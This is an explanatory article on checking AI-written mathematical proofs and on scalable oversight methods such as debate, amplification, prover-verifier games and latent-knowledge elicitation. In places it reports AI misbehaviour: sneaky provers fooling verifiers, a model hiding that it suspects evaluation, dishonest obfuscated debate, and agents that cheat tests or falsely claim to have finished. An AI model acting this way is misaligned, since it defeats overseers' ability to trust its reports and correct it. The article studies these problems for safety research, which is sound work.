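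At research level, the translation may cover only part of the work. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half with Lean code. Of the 290 results with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered everything, but a reader told only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

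A better practice is to list what the code covers. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table matching its theorems to the Lean code that proves them, and also lists the theorems and sections the code leaves out.

### Two very large proofs

Two projects in 2026 showed that formalizing existing proofs can work on a very large scale. The larger one concerns the theorem that lists all finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite systems of symmetries. The theorem's original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

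The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were serious enough for Axiom to single out. The most important involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result needed to show that the list is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to a claim that the theorem's 1986 proof depends on. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

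The finished Lean proof therefore establishes the classification, but it doesn't show that the 1986 argument was right. Readers know about the flaw because Axiom recorded where its proof departed from the literature. If the agents had repaired the gap and reported only that the code compiled, the result would have seemed to confirm the original argument.

Anthropic's project was to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents running the company's model Claude wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The agents followed a simplified account of Wiles's argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says they proved some of the deep theorems the argument uses only in the special cases they needed. Here too, the formal proof establishes the theorem but does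 not check Wiles's paper line by line.

The agents usually checked that an intermediate statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones. Missing one would have wasted time but couldn't have made the final theorem false, because Lean checks that the conclusion follows from what the agents proved. Only the final statement, a single line written by a person, had to be right, and Comparator confirmed that it matched Mathlib's version.

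The classification is much harder to check in this way. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of most of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But this reasoning wouldn't catch a definition so loose that it let in groups that don't belong.

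Some theorems from the same field are far easier to check. *FormaTheoria* (2026) formalizes the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major step towards the classification, and states it using only Mathlib's definitions.

Both projects started from theorems that mathematicians already accepted, and neither tested what happens to a bad proof of a true theorem. An agent that can replace faulty arguments could probably turn many such proofs into valid ones. The better the translator is at mathematics, the weaker the evidence its success provides about the original proof. To evaluate a policy's reasoning, the developer would have to forbid repairs, or record them as Axiom did and count them against the policy.

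The computing resources required also limit this approach. The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the result. Using that much is practical for one famous theorem, but not for every answer in a training run. Shorter proofs that rely on material already in Mathlib would need far less.

### Graders that read ordinary proofs

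A developer can also leave the proof untranslated and use a language model to grade it. The grader can mark down a flawed argument for a true theorem, whereas a translator might repair the flaw. But unlike Lean, the grader can accept a wrong proof because it is well written.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts mark 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7. They then measured how often AI graders came within one point of the experts' mark:

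| Grader | No extra material | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.5% | 65.3% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 57.0% | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6% | 39.9% | 70.0% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.0% | 50.4% | 39.7% |

When more than one expert marked the same proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. The best AI grader was about 11 percentage points behind, and it came that close only with help. Without a marking scheme or reference solution, all the AI graders were too generous, o3 by 0.9 points on average and GPT-4o by 2.6.

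Ma and colleagues also used their best grader, which combines several runs, to pick one of 16 proofs for each problem. The proofs it picked averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those picked with a simple right-or-wrong grader and 4.62 for those picked by the experts' marks. The result is promising for training, although the test had only 29 problems.

High agreement with human graders can be misleading. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), the open model GPT-OSS-120B matched the human verdicts on 87.67% of test proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, close to the human graders' own estimated accuracy of 90.4%. But a rule that ignores the mathematics got 65% right on the same proofs, which was better than GPT-4.1. The rule rejects any proof of a problem containing the word "triangle"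 and accepts the others only if they contain three hyphens in a row. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with hyphens.

Mahdavi and colleagues also trained a smaller grader, Qwen3-30B, on the human verdicts and tested it on 204 proofs from recent competitions. Before training, only 23% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Training raised this to 54%. Giving the untrained model a stricter prompt raised it to 58%, but the model then rejected correct proofs more often. On problems with numerical answers, training barely changed how often an accepted solution had the right answer. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the grader had learned to spot missing justifications and other faults of style more than mathematical errors.

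An imperfect grader can still be useful for training. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to write ordinary proofs, without Lean. The model first learned to imitate proofs by a much larger model. It then trained on its own attempts, which GPT-OSS-20B graded from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for each problem. The trained model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and 57% when it could use up to two million tokens on each problem. Qu and colleagues chose the 20B grader because it was faster than the 120B version and performed nearly as well in preliminary tests. They rejected the Qwen3 models they tried because those models couldn't reliably apply every part of the marking schemes.

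## Human overseers and scalable oversight

The tests of proof graders depended on experts who could mark a whole proof. For some questions, nobody knows enough to judge a whole answer. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's chest pain doesn't come from the heart but be unable to say whether it comes from the lungs, the stomach or a strained muscle.

### Asking a specialist what the answer is not

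Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from judgements of this kind. They use multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialist. The procedure for each question is:

1. Choose one option at random and send the question to the specialist responsible for it.
2. Ask only whether that option is the answer.
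3. If the specialist says yes, record it as the right answer. If not, record it as ruled out.
4. Compare the record with the option that the AI system chose.

A query can be rewritten for a human evaluator too. For a heart specialist, "What is wrong with this patient?" becomes "Is this a heart problem?", and the system's answer is left unchanged. The specialist can judge the case without seeing that answer, so that a persuasive explanation can't influence the verdict.

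Let K be the number of options, A the system's accuracy and p the rate at which it picks the ruled-out option. When the system is right, it never picks that option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the random choice in step 1 makes each of them equally likely to be the one ruled out. A wrong answer therefore matches the ruled-out option one time in K − 1:

$$p = \frac{1-A}{K-1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A = 1-(K-1)\,p$$

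If there are four options and the system picks the ruled-out one 12% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.12, or 64%. Yin and colleagues write the formula as A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where A is accuracy, K is the number of options, and q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option. Here q is 0.88, and 3 × 0.88 − 2 is also 0.64. The formula holds even if the system picks some wrong options more often than others, because the specialist is chosen at random whatever the system does.

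The formula measures the system as a whole but provides little information about any one answer. In this example, learning that an answer is not the ruled-out option raises the probability that it is right from 64% to only 73%.

A ruled-out option also contains less information than a right answer. With n labels, the variances of the two estimates are

$$\text{ruled-out options: } \frac{(A+K-2)(1-A)}{n} \qquad\quad \text{right answers: } \frac{A(1-A)}{n}$$

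At 64% accuracy on four-option questions, 1,000 ruled-out options give a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 right answers. Matching the precision of right answers takes about 4 times as many labels with four options per question and 23 times as many with 16. The procedure also yields some right answers, because about a quarter of the specialists in this example would say yes. Weighting 250 right answers and 750 ruled-out options by their precision gives a combined standard error of 2.3 points.

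Yin and colleagues tested the estimates on benchmarks that have answer keys. They used 300 labels of each kind for the first two columns of estimates, or 120 on the small GPQA benchmark. The last column adds a larger set of ruled-out options to the right answers:

| Benchmark | Accuracy on the full answer key | Right answers only | Ruled-out options only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 78.0% | 78.3% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
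| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (science) | 59.5% | 64.2% | 59.2% | 65.1% |
| MATH | 44.2% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 44.9% |
| MATH, with step-by-step reasoning | 83.9% | 84.9% | 80.4% | 83.9% |

Each estimate is an average of three runs. The close matches in the ruled-out column are partly due to luck, since a single run on GPQA had a standard error of over 9 points. The standard error reached 16 points on a set of 496 Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from.

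No specialists took part in the experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the labels from the answer keys by drawing a wrong option at random, so the formula's assumptions were true by construction. The results confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about how reliably a cardiologist can rule out heart disease.

The formula is quite sensitive to specialists' mistakes about which cases belong to their field. If specialists in the four-option example overlook one in ten of the cases in their field, they rule out some right answers, and the estimate falls from 64% to 59%. Choosing the option at random matters even more. If specialists could choose which option to reject, they might pick the least plausible one. A system that chose that option only 2% of the time would get an estimated accuracy of 94%.

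Yin and colleagues also used ruled-out options to guide two programs that design AI agents automatically by trying many designs and favouring those that score well. The resulting agents did better than standard hand-designed ones on science, maths and medical questions. For each program, the researchers tried both the corrected estimate and the uncorrected share q and reported whichever performed better, so a developer should expect slightly worse results.

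The method needs a list of options that covers the possible answers, and it needs a specialist for each option. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can take this form. If a large piece of software fails for an unknown reason, the engineers responsible for each component can check whether the fault is in theirs. It is much harder to see what the options would be for an essay or a research plan.

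### Testing oversight with the experts held back

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on work that the overseer can't fully evaluate unaided. These methods are hard to test because testers can't tell whether a method succeeded if nobody can evaluate the work.

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only assess the result at the end. The ordinary people stand in for future overseers of more capable systems, but here the experts can find their mistakes.

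Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version in which an answer key replaced the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. One group had specialized exam questions, and the other had questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with only five minutes for each, too little time to read the story. Participants with the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

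Each group had only five people, who all answered the same 100 questions, and the results leave out one person from each. Without the assistant, the two excluded people scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories, while the others averaged 57% and 49%. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because they did better than the model, which breaks the premise of the experiment. That is a fair reason, but it means the gains apply to people who know less than their assistant.

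The participants had no special method for questioning the assistant. They could ask for its reasons, check whether it contradicted itself and apply their own common sense. Proposals for scalable oversight are meant to improve on this. Some replace the overseer's question with easier ones, as in query rewriting, and others change what the model produces, as in output transformation.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two copies of a model defend opposite answers in front of a human judge. Suppose one copy supports its answer with ten claims, each resting on ten smaller claims, which each rest on ten steps. The judge has no time to check all 1,000 steps, but the other copy can identify the claim it disputes, then the smaller claim beneath it, then the faulty step. The judge then has to decide whether that step is right instead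 of whether the whole analysis is right.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one, while AI judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. This setting favoured debate because the debaters could quote the story and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate had mixed results when weaker AI judges could see all the material and were only less skilled than the debaters. The second setting is more like a person supervising a more capable system.

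The main theoretical objection is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into, say, 100 steps so that one of them must be wrong but neither side can tell which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only guess which step to attack. That guess has a 1% chance of being right, so the judge will probably examine a sound step and side with the dishonest debater.

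Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater breaks the claim into steps, and the other gives each step a probability of being true instead of finding the faulty one. If the honest debater rates each of 100 steps at 99%, and the steps are independent, the probability that they are all true is only 37%. The first debater can then challenge any of these probabilities, and the debate continues from there. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one needs.

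The proof assumes that small errors in the probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion much. That assumption fails for a long chain in which every step matters. In the example, raising each estimate from 99% to 99.9% raises the combined probability from 37% to 90%. The reply therefore covers some obfuscated arguments but doesn't eliminate the problem. The proof also concerns idealized debaters, and training real models to follow the honest strategy is a separate difficulty.

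### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

In amplification, a person splits a large question into parts, gives the parts to copies of an AI assistant, and combines their answers. Developers then train a new assistant to reproduce the combined answer directly. The person uses copies of the new assistant for larger questions, and the cycle repeats. Dash and colleagues' checklists for LLM judges resemble a single step of this process.

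Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tested splitting a task into smaller ones in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A model summarized short passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarized the whole book. People could judge each summary against the text it was based on without reading the book. The book summaries were sensible, but only about 5% of them matched the quality of summaries written by people.

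Some material loses its meaning when it is split up. In a detective novel, a missing key in chapter 2 may matter only because of a locked door in chapter 30. Someone judging a summary of chapter 2 alone has no reason to object if it leaves out the key. Amplification in its general form can address this, because the person at the top can go back and ask whether anyone lost a key. But this works only if the summary of chapter 30 contains enough to prompt the question and the person thinks to ask it.

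Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, splits up the evaluation of a piece of work but not the work itself. To judge a large program, a person might use one AI helper to test it and another to look for security holes. People train the helpers in the same way as the main model, starting with jobs that are easy to judge. The trained helpers then let people judge harder work, including the work of better helpers.

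The best-known evidence covers one level of this recursion. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases, and it found more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead an overseer to reject good code. People working with the critic found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. These results are reassuring for one level, but errors have more chances to accumulate when helpers train other helpers in a chain.

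Sometimes an expert can judge the work but doesn't have time to judge enough of it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one small model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI safety. Having an expert score every answer would have required on the order of 100,000 scores, so they used a weaker reward model for most of the scoring. Every so often, the expert wrote detailed comments on the newest answers, and the researchers trained the reward model to imitate those comments.

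| Source of the reward | Stories: share of the possible gain | Plans: share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Expert scores every answer | 100% | 100% |
| Weak reward model, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Weak reward model with a rubric based on expert feedback | 35%, with 50 times less feedback | 35%, with 30 times less |
| Weak reward model trained on expert feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times less | 100%, with 10 times less |

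The expert in each case was a stronger AI model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, and its scores were also the measure of success. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can learn an expert's taste with few resources, but not whether that taste is good. Training on the written comments worked better than training on the scores alone. Rubrics were disappointing, and for the plans they worked no better than the unchanged reward model.

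Ye and Benton describe their set-up as sandwiched, but their expert gives feedback throughout training, whereas the experts in Cotra's design stay out until the end. Ye and Benton's method is for people whose competence is scarce, and it doesn't extend that competence to harder work.

### Training a model to write answers that people can check

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI took the other route in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a large model, the prover, to solve school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The prover played two roles:

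- As a helpful prover, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier.
- As a sneaky prover, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution. The sneaky solutions exposed its weaknesses, so it became harder to fool, and the helpful prover had to write more clearly to convince it. Although no person took part in the game, people with limited time also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on. They judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately.

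The second result shows that training against a verifier can make false answers convincing to people as well as making true ones clear. Kirchner and colleagues knew which role the prover was playing because they had assigned it, and they used an answer key to set the rewards. An overseer of a more capable system would not know the prover's role or have an answer key.

The usual objection is that a model that has to write for a weak verifier solves fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, a loss known as the legibility tax. The decoupled game described earlier avoids this loss by leaving the rewriting to a second model, but that model may also repair the first one's reasoning.

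### Translating what a model knows

An answer can be clear and still leave out something the model knows. Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu set out this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system predicted the thief's movements, so its internal state reflects the theft, but a person watching the screen still sees a diamond.

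The proposed solution is to train a "reporter", a model that reads the system's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The reporter is an output transformation that starts from activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works, rather than a finished answer. It trains on questions that people can answer correctly, such as whether the diamond is there when the room is empty and the camera works.

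Two different reporters would do equally well on those data. One translates what the system knows, while the other works out and reports what a person watching the screen would believe. They disagree only when people are mistaken, and people can't supply correct training labels for those cases. When the thief puts up the photograph, the second reporter answers that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues considered many ways of penalizing this reporter, and for each one they found a way that training could still produce it.

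However, real networks may make the honest translation easier to learn. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They fitted simple classifiers to the models' activations on questions without Bob. On questions with Bob, the best classifier recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those in its training data.

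So these models still represented the right answer internally when they gave a wrong one. But the researchers had used a single keyword to induce the errors and had correct labels for the training questions. The right answer might be harder to find inside a model that had learned to predict human beliefs through extensive training on human text.

### Turning internal activity into text

A classifier can answer only the question it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that describes activations in open-ended text. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

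1. The verbalizer takes an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor takes only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training rewards the pair when the reproduced activation is close to the original. No person labels the descriptions, so training avoids the flaw in the diamond reporter, which was rewarded for saying what people already believe.

A different weakness of the method is that the reward depends on whether the reconstructor can use the text, not on whether the text is true in ordinary English. In principle, the two parts could develop a private code in which a remark about the weather stood for suspicion. Starting both as copies of a language model probably helps keep words close to their usual meanings, but the training doesn't require them to stay close.

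The descriptions became more informative during training in the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention it. The researchers supported their findings with other methods as well as the text. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents did better than agents without it.

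Such tools are becoming more important because models write down less of their thinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

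According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into text works well enough to be the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but it is not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An alarming description is a good reason to investigate, because other methods can then confirm or refute it. A harmless description is weaker evidence, because the translation may have left out what mattered.

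### When no evaluator is competent

All these methods need a person or model that can judge the question or output in its new form. Partitioned supervision needs a cardiologist who can recognize heart disease, and debate needs a judge who can settle a single step. The new form must also preserve the information that determines the verdict. If the summary doesn't mention the missing key, even a competent judge will approve the output.

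Research on AI safety is a hard case for both requirements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can choose the better of two research proposals. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to questions such as why defences that do well on benchmarks fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals.

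The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time. Most of the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each result has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the highest of the 19 scores is likely to be somewhat inflated by luck.

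Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together, the two figures imply that it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. On those pairs, the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points, though the sample is small.

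A more basic problem is that human researchers from separate pairs agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time before the discussions, where chance is 50%. Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement was 49% afterwards. It reached 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion, and rose further when they also required a gap of at least two points between the scores.

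The 77% therefore describes people's performance on the clearest cases. On most of the proposals, these experts were not reliable enough to serve as the evaluator for whom a developer translates the question. Even on the clear cases, the labels record which proposals researchers prefer, and nobody carried out the proposals to find out which would have taught them more.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could make it dangerous to hand safety research to AI agents, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model implies about a much more capable one.

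If people train agents on their approval of such work, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Some may also be unlike human errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for deceptive behaviour and gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Current agents also make many cruder errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can usually catch these errors today, but errors in more difficult work may be harder to spot.

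The paper questions whether debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling would solve the problem, and one of its four authors, Irving, helped to invent debate. Splitting up a question about safety still leaves some parts that are matters of judgement, such as how relevant one experiment is. The split is worthwhile if those parts are easier to judge than the whole question, but nobody knows how often they are.

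The answers to the parts also have to be combined. Suppose that ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model, and all ten report that it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that they would all miss it is about 0.0006%. But if there is a 10% chance that they share a mistaken assumption that makes them all miss it, the chance is at least 10%. Even if each study is sound on its own, a judge who approved them separately would be far too confident that the model is safe. Existing methods of splitting up questions have no good way to deal with shared errors.

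Human research has the same weakness, but later experiments have usually exposed earlier mistakes and allowed science to correct them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this may not work for a highly capable AI system, because a mistake could go unnoticed until the system is released.

One proposal is to test oversight methods on problems whose answers are known, but not to the overseer. Non-experts could supervise work in a field where experts can grade the outcome, as in sandwiching, or agents could continue a research project that was finished after their training data ended. Another proposal is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people can check. A separate agent would see only the condensed version and try to predict the original research's conclusions. Its accuracy would measure how much the condensed version preserves, though if the original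 conclusions share a mistake, a faithful condensation will preserve it too.
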